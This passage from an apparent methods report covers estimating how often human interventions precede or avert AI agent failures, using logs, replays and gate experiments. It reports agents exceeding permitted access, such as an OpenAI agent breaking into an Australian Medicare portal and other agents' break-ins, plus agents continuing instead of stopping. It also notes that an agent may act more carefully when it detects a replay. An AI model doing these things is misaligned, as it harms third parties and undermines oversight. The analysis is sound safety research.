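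Anthropic also found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. False positives alone could explain that gap only if Claude wrongly reported human involvement in at least 61% of the simplest-task calls that had none. The difference is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The correction works badly for serious failures because they are rare. Suppose the software catches all 40 and also flags 1% of the other runs. That adds about 1,000 false failures, and if these are unrelated to interventions, only about 5% of them will follow one. The share of serious failures preceded by an intervention would then appear to be 6% instead of 30%. Subtracting the false alarms requires knowing their rate, f, almost exactly. With f at 0.9%, the formula gives 140 serious failures instead of 40, and with f at 1.1% it gives a negative number, so a person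 should read every flagged run instead.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. The same calculation can estimate missing interventions. Suppose the log of one team's runs contains 400 interventions. Reviewers who haven't seen the log find 300 in emails, chat messages and interviews, and 200 of those are also in the log. The log therefore contains two thirds of the interventions that the reviewers found. If it also contains two thirds of all the others, the total is

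400 × 300 / 200 = 600

Between them, the two sources found 500, so about 100 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that both sources cover the same runs, that the analyst matches their records correctly, and that an intervention in the log is no more likely than any other to appear in the review. If clock errors caused the analyst to miss 20 of the 200 matches, for example, the estimate would rise to 667.

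Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because some interventions leave traces everywhere and others leave almost none. Suppose people actually intervened 800 times, half the time with the stop button and half by editing files by hand.

| Kind of intervention | True number | In the log | Found by review | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | 400 | 300 | 250 | 187.5 |
| Editing by hand | 400 | 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
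| Total | 800 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The two sources are independent within each kind, but combining the kinds gives an estimate of 600, which is 200 too low. The statistical 95% interval, about 566 to 634, excludes the true total of 800. Estimating each kind separately gives the correct answer of 400 for each, but the analyst has to know which distinction matters. An overlap of 12 or 13 is also too small for a precise estimate.

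Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the reviewers mostly read runs where the log shows no intervention, the overlap might be only 50, and the formula would give 2,400.

An analyst can show how much the independence assumption matters by varying the odds ratio, which is the odds that the review finds an intervention when the log contains it, divided by the odds when the log doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the two sources are independent and implies that both missed 100 interventions. An odds ratio of 3, the value in the table above, implies that they missed 300, and 5 implies 500, so the total ranges from 600 to 1,000. Data from two sources can't show which odds ratio is right, but a third source would help.

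The method is even less reliable for rare failures. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins like the four it already knew of, it found the same four. The formula then gives a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none missing. But a search that detects only half of such break-ins would still find all four known ones 6% of the time. Both the original investigation and the wider search could also have missed a break-in that left little trace in the transcripts.

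### Imputing missing events

Imputation fills the gaps in a log with plausible events. Mei, Qin and Eisner (2019), in *Imputing Missing Events in Continuous-Time Event Streams*, did this for point processes, the models of event sequences described above. Their method needs a model of what complete sequences look like and a model of how events go missing. With x for the observed events and z for a possible set of missing ones, Bayes' theorem gives

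P(z given x) ∝ P(complete sequence x and z) × P(exactly z goes missing)

Suppose a log shows an agent pausing and then changing its plan, with no correction from the user recorded. Users make corrections at 20% of pauses, and agents change their plan after 80% of corrections and after 10% of pauses without one. If the log misses half of all corrections, 8% of pauses have an unlogged correction followed by a change of plan (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5), and another 8% have a change of plan without any correction (0.8 × 0.1). There is therefore a 50% chance that the user made a correction. If the log misses only a tenth of corrections, the chance is 17%.

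The result therefore depends on the recording rate even if every correction is equally likely to go missing. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the process that removed them can be ignored. Mei and colleagues point out that event sequences normally don't meet this condition, because the probability of the gaps depends on how many events are missing, which nobody has observed.

A long log has too many possible sets of missing events to check each one, so Mei and colleagues sample them. Their simpler method, particle filtering, generates a sequence from start to finish and inserts the observed events at their recorded times. It gives a sequence less weight if an observed event was unlikely given the events before it. Most sequences match later events poorly. Particle smoothing produces fewer poor matches by using a second neural network that reads the observed events backwards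 from the end, so each guess takes later events into account. For an agent, a sudden change of plan at step 30 would make the method more likely to propose a correction at step 29.

Mei and colleagues tested particle smoothing and particle filtering on ten artificial datasets, on lift movements in a building and on New York taxi journeys. In one taxi test, they hid every pick-up and tried to infer them from the drop-offs. In other tests, they hid between 10% and 90% of all events at random. Particle smoothing consistently did better than particle filtering. But they had trained their models on complete sequences, and they knew exactly how the events went missing because they had hidden them. A company using these methods would need some fully recorded runs for training and a good estimate of its recording rates.

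The software can combine the samples into one best guess at the missing events, but an analyst estimating a probability should average over all the samples. If each of 100 runs has a 30% chance of a hidden intervention, the best guess for each run will usually be that there was none, even though about 30 of the runs had one. Imputation is also unlikely to recover missing serious failures, because a model trained on very few of them can't learn which events usually occur around one.

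### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest prior-intervention shares that the missing records allow. In the invented log, 28 of the 40 serious failures have no recorded intervention before them. The share is 30% if none of those 28 had an intervention and 100% if all did.

The post-intervention failure rate, counted by runs, is lowest if every run had an intervention and the missing interventions never preceded a failure. It would then be 12 of 100,000, or 0.012%. The rate is highest if the only missing interventions are those before the 28 failures, which gives 40 of 5,025, or 0.80%. Both bounds assume that the recorded events are real and that no serious failures are missing.

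Such wide bounds are of little use by themselves, but they show where more investigation would help. If investigators studied the 28 failures and found that 5 had an earlier intervention, 20 had none, and 3 could not be determined, the share would have to be between 42.5% and 50%. That range reflects only the uncertainty from missing records. It widens to between 27% and 66% if we also account for the small number of failures.

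Missing failures widen the bounds too. If up to 10 serious failures are missing and the record of interventions is complete, the share could be from 24% (12 of 50) to 44% (22 of 50). Without a limit on the number of missing failures, the share could be almost anything.

Bounds can still answer a question if every value between them gives the same answer. In Bouke's audit, 13 of the 22 incident reports state that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help, and another 5 are unclear. The true number is between 13 and 18, so most of the agents continued. Six reports describe a task that the agent couldn't complete within its permitted scope, and nine are unclear. That number is between 6 and 15, so we can't tell whether most of the incidents involved such a task.

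### A breach that took 54 days to find

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
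|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

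Bouke dates the breach to 18 June and its detection to 11 August. The breach happened between 4 and 5 in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC and in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. That count seems to combine a foreign date for the breach with an Australian date for the email, because the gap is 83 days when both dates use the same time zone. One day hardly matters here, but the same mistake could reverse the order of an intervention and a failure that happened a few hours apart.

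OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In July, its records would have shown a research task with no known serious failure. The Australian government didn't notice the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

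Whether this was a serious failure depends on the threshold. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. If an investigation found such access months later, an analyst with a strict threshold would have to add a serious failure to June's count.

### Why recent months look safer

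Failures that nobody has found yet are mostly recent. In Bouke's list, 13 incidents date from April to July 2026. The public knew of 4 of them at the end of July, 7 at the end of August and all 13 by late September. A count made at the end of July would have included less than a third of the incidents now known, and more may still emerge.

The disclosure delays in such a list also tend to look too short. For the 19 incidents where the months of the event and its disclosure are both known, the median delay was three months. But Bouke's search ended on 26 September, so an incident from July could be on the list only if someone had disclosed it within about two months. Slower disclosures of recent incidents are missing, and including them would raise the median.

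Reporting-delay models correct recent counts by estimating what share of failures people normally know about after a given time. Suppose a company has the same amount of agent activity each month and counts its failures at the end of June.

| Month of failure | Failures known so far | Share normally known by then | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| April | 9 | 90% | 10 |
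| May | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| June | 5 | 50% | 10 |

The corrected number of failures hasn't changed since March, although the number of known failures has halved. The correction is least certain for June, the latest month. June's five known failures are consistent with an average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7, so the corrected figure could be between 3 and 23.

The company can avoid the bias towards short delays by estimating the shares in steps from older months. Suppose that 62.5% of the failures known one month after the end of the month in which they happened were already known when that month ended. Suppose also that 88.9% of those known after two months were known after one, and 90% of those known after three months were known after two. Multiplying the three percentages gives the 50% for June. Each step uses only months old enough to provide both counts.

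The model assumes that the pattern of delays is stable and that every failure is found within three months, so it can't count failures that nobody finds. A single large review can also change the pattern of delays. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own past security tests and found three earlier break-ins, according to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. A model fitted before such a review would miss the backlog, and one fitted afterwards might wrongly predict another. Recording how each failure was found lets the analyst model routine discoveries separately from those made in large reviews.

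Delays also differ between kinds of failure. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI puts misalignment cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. When the company published its first six reports in September, all came from faster tracks and the Australian case was absent. An outsider who estimated delays from those six reports would underestimate how long harm to third parties takes to become public. Analysts should therefore estimate delays separately for each kind of failure if they have enough cases.

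Late discovery of failures can distort the prior-intervention share even if the log contains every intervention. A failure may be found sooner if someone had already intervened in the run and was watching the agent. Suppose the company has found all 12 failures with a prior intervention but only half of the 28 without one. The share would appear to be 12 of 26, or 46%, and would fall to 30% once the company found the rest. The company must also still have the log to tell whether a late-discovered failure had a prior intervention. If it deletes logs after 30 days, a failure found after 54 days will have no record of earlier interventions.

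## Failures that interventions prevented

If a user stops an agent before it deletes a table, the deletion never happens, so investigators cannot find evidence of it as they might for a failure that happened but went unrecorded. The averted share, which is the share of would-be failures that interventions prevented, depends on such events. In the invented log of 100,000 runs, it could be anywhere from zero to just over 99%, and ten times as many runs would not narrow that range.

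### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose users stop 100 of 1,000 runs early. Of the other 900, 9 end in a serious failure and 891 complete. Two very different situations could produce this log.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that users stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Serious failures in the log | 9 | 9 |
| Completions in the log | 891 | 891 |
| Stopped runs that would have failed | 1 | 60 |
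| Failures if nobody had intervened | 10 | 69 |
| Averted share | 10% | 87% |

In World A, users stop runs for reasons unrelated to danger, such as having to leave for a meeting, so the stopped runs are as risky as the rest. In World B, users recognise dangerous commands and stop most of them. Only the first three rows appear in the log.

An analyst cannot tell the two worlds apart from the times of interventions and failures without further assumptions. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*. He considered an animal exposed to several diseases, each with a potential time of death, the age at which the animal would die if that disease were the only risk. The experimenter observes only the earliest of these times and its cause. For an agent, one potential time is when a user would step in, and the other is when a serious failure would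 occur if nobody did.

Tsiatis showed that, whatever times and causes an experiment produces, some model with independent potential times reproduces them exactly. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit a log perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen without interventions.

Assuming independence can cause a large error. In his worked example, 61% of animals would survive to time 5 if the first of two risks were the only one. Even with unlimited data, an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 47% or 17%, depending on how strongly the two potential times of death are related. The assumption overstated the danger because animals prone to an early death from one cause tended to be safe from the other for longer. With agents, it probably understates the danger, since users tend to stop the runs that are closest to failing.

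Without further assumptions, the log gives only a range for the number of failures that would have occurred without interventions. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Peterson with the narrowest limits that hold at each moment. For the 1,000 runs, the limits are 9 failures if no stopped run would have failed and 109 if all of them would have. Recorded features of each run, such as task type, can reduce the range to a single answer under conditions set out in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989). Those conditions apply to models in which a feature multiplies the hazard or stretches time by a constant factor, so the single answer still depends on assuming such a model.

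### People step in when danger is already high

Comparing runs with and without an intervention doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had intervened, because the same danger can lead to both an intervention and a failure. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose that the agent had write access to a live database in 950 runs of the invented log, and that users watched those runs more closely.

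| Runs | Failures after an intervention | Failures with no earlier intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to live data | 12 of 720 (1.7%) | 23 of 230 (10%) |
| No write access | 0 of 4,277 | 5 of 94,773 (0.005%) |
| All | 12 of 4,997 (0.24%) | 28 of 95,003 (0.03%) |

Failures are about eight times as common after an intervention over all runs, but a sixth as common among runs with write access. If the 720 write-access runs with an intervention had been as risky as the 230 without one, 72 of them would have failed without the intervention, instead of 12. On balance, interventions would have prevented 60 failures, for an averted share of 60%.

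That calculation depends on how comparable the 720 runs are to the 230. Users who read each command see more than whether the agent has write access, and this may affect which runs they stop. If they picked out the worst runs, so that 20% of the 720 would otherwise have failed, interventions prevented 132 failures and the averted share is 77%. If they mostly stopped slow but harmless runs, and only 5% would have failed, the share is 38%.

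### Selective labels and weighting

Researchers who study decisions in courts, hospitals and banks call this difficulty the selective-labels problem, because a person's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether they would have missed the trial or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decisions it is meant to improve. A company that trains a failure detector on its agents' logs has the same problem. If it labels every run that a person stopped as "no failure", the detector will learn to classify some of the most dangerous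 behaviour as safe.

One remedy is to give more weight to runs that continued although someone might well have stopped them. Statisticians call these inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. Let pₛ be the probability of an intervention at step s, estimated from everything the log shows up to that point. A run that is still going after step t without an intervention gets the weight

1 / [(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ)]

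If the chance of an intervention was 5% at each of ten steps, a run that nobody stopped gets a weight of 1.67, so it is counted as one run plus two thirds of a similar run that someone stopped.

Of the 950 runs with write access in the table above, 230 went on without an intervention, so each of those counts 4.13 times, and their 23 failures count as 95. The five other failures count about 1.05 times each. This gives an estimate of 100 failures if no one had intervened. Since 40 happened, interventions prevented an estimated 60. An analyst who treated interventions as ordinary censoring, without the weights, would have estimated 29 failures, fewer than the 40 that happened with interventions.

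The weights are valid only if the log contains everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the risk of failure, and if some runs of every kind continued. If users had stopped 949 of the 950 runs, the remaining one would count 950 times, and if they had stopped all 950, there would be nothing to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both assumptions for its point estimates and gives only ranges for cases where the decision-maker sees more than the record contains. People who supervise agents usually do see more. For example, they know which table matters, and the log may not include that information.

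Another approach, used in medicine, is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting neurological recovery when treatment decisions hide the outcome for some patients. It uses the real outcome where there is one and experts' guesses where there isn't. Engineers could judge stopped runs the same way. They should see only the part of each run before the intervention, along with some runs that nobody stopped, because knowing that a user was alarmed would probably affect their judgement.

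### Waymo's simulations after takeovers

Instead of guessing the rest of a run, a company can let it play out somewhere harmless. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for automated vehicles in the Phoenix area. Their data cover 6.1 million miles that the vehicles drove in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody there. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what the vehicle would have done:

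1. It started the software version that the vehicle had been using from the position, speed and acceleration at the moment of takeover, and fed it the recorded sensor data.
2. It checked whether the simulated path overlapped the recorded position of another road user.
3. If so, it replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so if the simulation replayed that driver's recorded motion, the car would hit the slower simulated vehicle.

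The vehicles had 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and according to simulations, operators prevented another 27. Two of the 20 happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated and reported 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Takeovers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts, or 57%. None of the 47 would have been likely to cause severe injuries. Eight, including five simulated ones, were bad enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

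The simulation found no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, so almost all of them were unnecessary for avoiding one. The 29 contacts it did find made up less than 0.1%, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. Together, the takeovers still prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some apparent misses might have been collisions, for instance if another driver had been distracted. Their method could remove a simulated contact but not add one, because it ran the model of human reactions only when the paths overlapped. The model also produced a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. These problems were manageable because a few seconds of simulation were enough, whereas a coding agent may need another hour to reach its failure.

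### Restarting software agents

A software agent's environment is easier to copy than a road. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. To test an intervention, their software repeats the recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every response matches the original byte for byte. It then carries out a replacement action and lets the same agent continue alone, five times. As a control, it repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

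The control is necessary because an agent can behave differently each time it runs. Canale and Soulis chose failures that agents tended to repeat, but when they restarted these runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. Without a control, an evaluator would wrongly credit the intervention with those successes.

In one part of the study, five models supervised recordings of 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could replace that action, but it could do this only once per run and was not told how the run had ended.

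| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success rate on failing runs | Successful runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

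Three supervisors each intervened in all 62 failing runs, but their gains correspond to about 27, 20 and 19 rescued runs. Counting every intervention in a failing run as a prevented failure would have given 62 for each supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol was better at finding corrections afterwards, when it could read the whole run and knew the run had failed (45.2 points).

The supervisors were models, so none of the interventions came from a person. A "failure" could be a refund that was wrong by a cent, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. The numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the design would also work for human interventions if the company can restore the agent's environment.

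In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used restarts to study what would happen if a company made an agent's gate stricter. A gate is software that allows, refuses or stops an action according to a risk score. Their logs came from agents whose actions had all gone ahead. Such a log is nearly enough to evaluate a gate that ends the run, because it already contains everything up to the stop, but it must also record when harm occurred. Using 300 test runs, the researchers could certify that a stopping gate kept the share of runs with harm below 6.4% when the log included this timing, but only below 15.9% when it did not.

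A gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because the logs don't contain the refusal or the agent's response to it. The same problem arises when estimating what would have happened without an intervention, because the agent would have continued past the point where the log shows it stopping.

The main experiment used 7,200 logged runs of an agent using a command line in a sandbox. The researchers defined harm as breaking a written policy. One candidate gate would have refused at least one action in 14% of the runs, and the other in 41%. The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring action, so they could restart only the affected runs, from the first refusal.

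| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate with restarts | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They could not decide on either gate from the log alone. With the restarts, they rejected Gate 1 and approved Gate 2, as they would have after the live test. The restarts took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions, though the researchers worked out the size of that test only after seeing the results.

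### Replaying 500 interventions

The company with the invented log could use the same method to find its averted share. It would randomly pick 500 of the 4,985 interventions in runs without a serious failure. For each, it would restore a copy of the agent, its conversation and its database to the moment before the intervention, replace outside services with simulated ones, and let the agent work to the end with nobody stepping in.

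Suppose 6 of the 500 replays (1.2%) end in a serious failure. At that rate, the 4,985 interventions averted about 60 failures. Another 40 failures happened, so the averted share is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

The exact 95% interval for 6 failures in 500 replays is 0.44% to 2.6%, or 22 to 129 averted failures. The averted share is therefore between about 35% and 76%. With 24 failures in 2,000 replays, the range would narrow to between 49% and 69%.

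Choosing the replays well can help as much as adding more. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that, for a fixed model and threshold, it is best to reveal hidden outcomes in order of how much uncertainty each removes per unit of cost. In the confounding example, 708 of the 4,985 interventions came in runs with write access to live data. If the company used all 500 replays on those and found 42 failures, the range would be 52% to 66%. But the company would miss any failures that interventions had prevented in the other 4,277 runs, so it should keep some replays for those runs.

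The company should also replay the 12 runs in which a failure followed the intervention. If the agent fails in only 7 of them on average without the intervention, the interventions caused about 5 failures, so the net reduction is 55 instead of 60. Each run needs many replays, because one successful continuation could be luck. The company should replay each run with the original intervention left in as well, as Canale and Soulis did with the agent's original action, to measure how often the failure recurs.

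### When to trust a replay

A replay is reliable only if nothing changes except the intervention. Zhao and colleagues found that the original model, given its logged inputs and random seeds, reproduced every run they tried, while a newer model reproduced none of 99. A company that replays last year's interventions with this year's model therefore measures how dangerous the new model would be in last year's situations.

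The agent also must not know about the change. When the researchers mentioned the gate in an agent's instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than the replays had predicted. In a company's replay, an agent that notices it is working in a copy may be more careful than it was with real customers' data.

Finally, the restored state has to match the original. In one test, a second agent took over a first agent's unfinished work. The second agent caused harm in 11.5% of runs when it took over live, 11.8% to 11.9% when it started from the saved workspace, and 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace.

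Small restoration errors matter much more when failures are rare. Zhao and colleagues prove that such an error can shift the estimated harm by at most its size multiplied by the share of runs that need replaying. If imperfect copies changed the chance of a serious failure by half a percentage point, the company's estimate of 60 averted failures could be off by 25, and more replays would not reduce that error. In all four of the researchers' comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the replays predicted. A gap of that size hardly matters for a gate with harm in 16% of runs, but it would matter a great deal for an estimate of 1.2%.

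Replaying a run without a human intervention also requires deciding whether the user can step in later. A user who misses a dangerous command at step 12 might catch the next one at step 13. The averted share compares supervision with no supervision, so the agent should run to the end of the replay without intervention. Estimating the effect of a single refusal would require a simulated user who can still step in later.

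### Withholding interventions at random

A company can also observe what happens without interventions by randomly withholding some of them. If it withheld a tenth of its 5,000 interventions, about 7 of those 500 runs would end in a serious failure, instead of about 1. Because the company set the probability of withholding, it can count each failure in the withheld group ten times to estimate the total for all 5,000, without modeling why people intervene. This would cause about six additional failures, so it makes sense only where a failure does little damage, such as on a test copy of a database or for edits that someone can easily undo.

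Ignoring a user who presses stop would be dangerous and deceptive, even in an experiment. A company can instead randomise the opportunity to intervene, for example by skipping the approval request for one in ten actions on test data. This measures the effect of asking for approval, which is smaller than the effect of a refusal because users would have approved most of those actions anyway.

Automated gates need some randomness for the same reason. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes how a gate that always blocks low-scoring actions removes the evidence that could show a score is wrong. It proposes giving every action some minimum probability of going ahead. A company would have to use a sandbox for actions that could wipe a server.

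Randomising whole runs takes far more data. The company would need about 30,000 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a failure rate of 0.10% without supervision and 0.04% with it. It would also have to accept about 18 additional serious failures.

### When interventions do more harm than good

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without interventions. After each step, a small critic model estimated how likely the agent was to fail. If the estimate exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

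Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interventions. Interventions turn a share r of those failures into successes, and a share d of the successes into failures. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive if p × r is greater than d − p × d, or p × (r + d) greater than d. Interventions therefore help only when p exceeds a threshold:

p* = d / (r + d)

If interventions ruin successes as often as they rescue failures, p* is 50%, and they help only an agent that fails more than half the time. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best of four versions of the intervention.

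| Agent's model | HotPotQA (research questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated housework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

Given one failing and one succeeding example, the critic ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. But on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent random interventions. Most of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent abandoned a correct answer it was about to give. Even a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 percentage points.

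Interventions helped mainly on ALFWorld, where agents failed at least 84% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues found that 3 of the 12 combinations of model and intervention performed slightly below the baseline there, although they write that no intervention reduced performance.

They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks to estimate p, r and d before switching interventions on. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was 12% and d was 56%. Those values of r and d put p*, the failure rate above which interventions help, at 82%, so interventions should have helped, and in the full test they did. The percentages would fit 150 runs with only 16 successes, 9 of which became failures with interventions on. The exact confidence interval for d would then be 30% to 80%, and p* could be anywhere from 71% to 87% even if r were exactly right.

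The interventions may not have caused all 9 of those failures, either. An agent that succeeds one time in nine will often fail a second attempt at a task it has just completed. If interventions had no effect and every task were equally hard, r would be 11%, d would be 89%, and p* would equal the failure rate. Chance variation therefore makes interventions seem more disruptive than they are, but it doesn't bias the decision in either direction. Running the tasks twice without interventions would show how much of the apparent disruption is due to chance.

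The threshold is also the same however severe the failure is. If preventing a failure matters k times as much as preserving a success, the threshold becomes d / (d + k × r). With the pilot's values of r and d, setting k to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 82% to about 0.5%. Clumsy interventions can therefore be worthwhile if they prevent the loss of a customer database, even if they would do more harm than good against ordinary mistakes.

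In the invented log, interventions prevented 60 serious failures and caused 5. Someone intervened before any failure in 4,997 runs, of which 67 (1.3%) would have failed if left alone. Interventions prevented failure in 90% of those 67 runs (r) and caused it in 0.1% of the others (d), so the threshold p* is 0.11%. The 1.3% failure rate is far above that, so the interventions were well worth making. But only 95 of all 100,000 runs (0.095%) would have failed without interventions, which is below the threshold. If users had intervened in every run with the same r and d, they would have prevented about 85 serious failures and caused about 100.

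## How the estimates are validated

A company that reports a prior-intervention share of 30% could be wrong in several ways. Its reviewers may have misread the runs, or its formula may give the wrong answer even with correct labels. The figure may be right for last year but a poor forecast for this year, or it may hold only for the team that produced the log. Each possible error needs its own test, and passing one test is little evidence against the other errors. For example, *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* reports that early evaluations of the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments across Europe adopted to rank patients by urgency, looked at whether staff agreed on the rankings, not at how well the rankings predicted what happened to patients.

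### Second coders

The simplest check on labels is to have a second person label the same cases without seeing the first person's answers. Bouke did this for all 22 incident reports in the audit.

| Question | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did several agents act together? | 86% | 48% | 0.74 |
| Did the agent stop safely? | 77% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Could the agent have completed the task within its permitted scope? | 55% | 32% | 0.33 |

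The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 if the readers do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree. The chance column can be calculated from the other two. In nearly all the disagreements on the last question, one reader inferred an answer and the other recorded "unknown". Better training for the readers wouldn't fix that, because the reports left the information out. Bouke tightened the rule for safe stopping so that "no" now requires a statement that the agent continued.

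When two readers disagree, they may both be wrong. In Bouke's other audit, of 102 safety evaluations, a third pass rechecked 50 of them against the original sources. It changed the first reader's answer in 108 of 550 decisions, and in 57 of those 108 the final answer didn't match any earlier reading.

When failures are rare, the percentage of runs on which coders agree is a poor measure of reliability. If two coders each find 10 serious failures in the same 1,000 runs but have only 5 in common, they agree on 99% of the runs but disagree on 10 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49 and better reflects this disagreement.

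Disagreement between coders matters only as far as it changes the estimate, and readers can use a range more easily than a kappa statistic. If both coders see an earlier intervention in 10 of 40 failed runs, neither sees one in 24, and they disagree on 6, then the share of failures preceded by an intervention is between 25% and 40%, depending on how those 6 are resolved.

### Planted interventions

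Two coders can agree perfectly and both miss an intervention that was never logged. To measure how many interventions the log captures, a company can have testers work with the agent on a test system, intervene according to a script, and write down the time of each intervention. An analyst who hasn't seen the script then looks for these interventions in the log. In this invented example, the last column comes from screen recordings of real users.

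| Planted intervention | Planted | Found in the log | Share of real users' interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an action | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| Pressing the stop button | 50 | 47 | 30% |
| Correcting a file in another program | 50 | 6 | 20% |
| Closing the window | 50 | 0 | 10% |

The log captured 103 of the 200 planted interventions, or 52%. Real users refuse actions more often than the script did, and weighting each row by the last column to account for this gives a capture rate of 71%. A company that used 52% to correct for missed interventions would therefore overestimate how many occurred.

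The testers' notes also show whether the log records events in the right order. If a tester stops the agent just before a planted failure but the log puts the stop after it, the log probably misorders real interventions and failures too. The main weakness is that testers know what they are testing, so they may press the stop button more cleanly than a worried user would. The company must also remove the planted events before calculating anything else.

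### Simulated logs

Analysts don't know the true probability behind real data, so they can't check an estimate against it. They can instead simulate logs with known hazards, corrupt them in realistic ways, and count how often the 95% interval contains the true value. The simulation below uses the hazards from the multi-state model above.

1. Start a run with the agent working. At each step, it completes the task with probability 0.02, a person takes over with probability 0.004, and a serious failure happens with probability 0.0001.
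2. After a takeover, the person finishes the task with probability one third and otherwise returns control to the agent. From then on, the failure probability is 0.0005 per step, and the other two stay the same.
3. Generate runs until 40 have ended in a serious failure, which takes about 6,000 runs. These make up one log.
4. Delete each takeover from the log with probability one half, whatever happened in the run.
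5. Calculate the share of the 40 failures with a recorded takeover before them, and its exact 95% interval.
6. Check whether the interval contains the true share, which is 37.9% with these hazards.
7. Repeat for 10,000 logs.

This design is simple enough to calculate the answers directly from the binomial distribution, and the results from 10,000 simulated logs should be within about one percentage point of those answers.

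| Analysis | Average estimate | Intervals that contain the true share |
|---|---|---|
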